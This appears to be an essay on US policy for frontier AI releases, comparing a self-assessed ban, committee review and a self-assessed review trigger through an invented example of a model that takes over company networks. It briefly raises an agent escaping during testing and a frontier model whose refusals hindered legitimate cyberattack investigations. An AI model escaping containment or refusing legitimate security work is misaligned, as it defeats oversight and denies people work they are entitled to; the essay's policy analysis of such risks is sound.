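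In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers, the same open standard that applies to factory owners. Developers would judge for themselves what was reasonable until an official disagreed. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

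### One release under three systems

Suppose an American developer has finished a model and plans to sell access to it next month through its own servers. In the company's tests, the model took control of 40 of 100 realistic copies of company networks on the first attempt, without human help. Security teams want to use it to check their own networks for weaknesses, but criminals would also want it for finding networks they can break into.

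Congress could respond in three ways. It could ban the release of any model that takes over more than 50 networks and leave developers to run the test. It could send every frontier release to a committee. Or it could require a review only for models that take over more than 20 networks and let developers determine whether theirs do. The figures and the rest of the example are invented.

| Networks taken over | Self-assessed ban above 50 | Committee for every release | Self-assessed trigger above 20 |
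|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Release at once | Review, then probably clearance | Release at once |
| 40 | Release at once | Review, then probably conditions | Review, then probably conditions |
| 60 | No release | Review, then strict conditions or refusal | Review, then strict conditions or refusal |

**The self-assessed ban.** The company runs the published test, records 40 and releases the model the same day. It knew the answer before it set the date, and the government spent nothing on the decision. The likely failure is that the test measures the model under one set of conditions and attackers use another. If the model had the same 40 percent chance against every network, and each attempt were independent, two attempts would succeed against

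1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of them,

which is above the limit. In practice some networks would resist every attempt, so the real figure would be lower, but criminals would also try more than twice. The developer could even keep to the rule honestly and add better tools a month later, which would make the same model more dangerous without another release.

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the company judges itself with a great deal of money at stake. An investor who misses one deal can usually find another, but a developer may have spent years on a model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company its law covers. The European maximum, 3 percent of annual revenue, equals about 11 days' revenue.

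Defenders of a ban can reply that cheating would be hard to hide. CFIUS has to search thousands of deals for the few it should have reviewed, while officials could buy access to every leading model on the day of its release and repeat the test. This reply is strong if the model runs only on the developer's own servers and officials can order its withdrawal as well as fine the company. It is weaker if anyone can download the model, because officials can't recall the copies people downloaded before the second test was finished.

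The ban also works poorly for a model that scores 60, because it keeps the model from hospitals that could have used it to repair their systems, as well as from criminals.

Under committee review, the company files its test results and waits. Officials repeat the tests with more attempts and better tools, and the intelligence agencies add what they know about who is planning attacks and which weaknesses those attackers already use. The committee then proposes terms. For the first 60 days, the company might sell access only to vetted security teams, check their identities and keep records of what they do. It could open the model to everyone after software makers had fixed the flaws the model found.

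Conditions suit this case better than they suit many foreign purchases, because the company's servers can record every request to the model, while a CFIUS monitor can't listen to private conversations. Someone still has to read the records, or write software that does, and a customer using a stolen identity may look normal.

Case-by-case review is most likely to fail by being too slow. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30. If each review took six people a month, the office could handle five at a time, or 60 a year. That is just enough for five developers that each file once a month, with no staff left for other work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives CAISI's budget as $15 million, which is about a third of CFIUS's. If the committee ran out of time, it might ask the developer to withdraw and refile, as CFIUS does. By then the developer might have a better version and want approval for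 that instead.

Rasser replies that a 30-day review would mostly run alongside tests the company already does, and costs much less than an unexpected shutdown. This argument is persuasive if the deadline holds. The CFIUS record on refilings gives reason to doubt it would, unless the law limited the review time for each model instead of each filing.

Political pressure is a more serious objection to committee review. Most foreign buyers go before CFIUS once or a few times. An AI developer would have to return with every model and could not avoid the committee by making something else. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Under a committee, a company in such a dispute might need the same department's consent for its next release. It could drop its demands, or change how its model answers political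 questions, without anyone having put a threat in writing, and the public would see only an approval.

Pressure can also make developers too cautious. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) warns that American developers may overcorrect in response to a secret process, and that customers may then turn to Chinese models. It mentions a frontier model whose refusals hindered legitimate investigations of cyberattacks.

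Rasser answers that the government already has this power and, as the June order showed, uses it with fewer limits than a proper agency would. Such an agency would have leaders with fixed terms, issue written findings, be subject to court review, and get its money from Congress instead of the industry. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure and a way for Congress to override a restriction.

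I would not go as far as Rasser's claim that such an agency must carry less risk of capture than the present system.

An official who must approve every release has many more chances to apply quiet pressure than one who steps in during a crisis. The most useful protection would be a deadline after which the developer could lawfully release the model, because officials could not then punish a company just by delaying. Court review would matter too, but a close copy of CFIUS would provide little of it, because Congress has barred courts from reviewing the President's decisions on foreign purchases. Courts can still insist on a fair procedure, as the Ralls case showed.

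Under a self-assessed trigger, the company tests its own model and files for review if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 20, a developer whose model scored 40 would file, while one whose model scored 10 would release it and send in a report. After a filing, officials have 30 days to test the model and set conditions like those above. The threshold can be much lower than the ban's because crossing it delays the release by a month instead of preventing it, and because officials can correct the errors of a crude test when they examine the model. Britain's rules for mandatory sectors work in roughly this way.

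The system is most likely to fail at the first step, because a developer that wants to avoid the wait has a reason to test less thoroughly. It could give the model few tools, stop after one attempt and record 19. Officials would need the power to call in a model below the threshold, as the European Commission can, and a rule on how hard developers must try when they test. Nobody has finished writing such a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework for leaving most of the measurement methods and threshold definitions to the government.

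A critic can also object that, if models keep improving, every frontier model will score above 20 within a year or two, and the committee will have to review every release. Supporters can reply that officials could raise the threshold once they had learned which models were harmless, and that smaller developers' models would stay below it in the meantime. But raising it would require officials to say publicly that a skill they once treated as dangerous no longer needs review, and they would be blamed if they were wrong.

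All three systems would still miss an agent that escapes during testing, because each applies only when a developer releases a model. Congress could add an earlier trigger, such as the first time a developer lets a model above the line run with access to a network. A 30-day wait at that point would hold up a lot of work, since engineers may start hundreds of such runs in a week. A standing agreement would suit this stage better. The developer would accept lasting conditions on how it isolates its models, who watches them and how quickly it reports an escape, and inspectors could visit at any time.

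CFIUS already supervises agreements that last for years. This supervision may be more useful for overseeing AI developers than its review of individual deals, because their work has no closing date. It would also place inspectors permanently inside a handful of companies, so the protections against political pressure would have to cover them as well as the committee.
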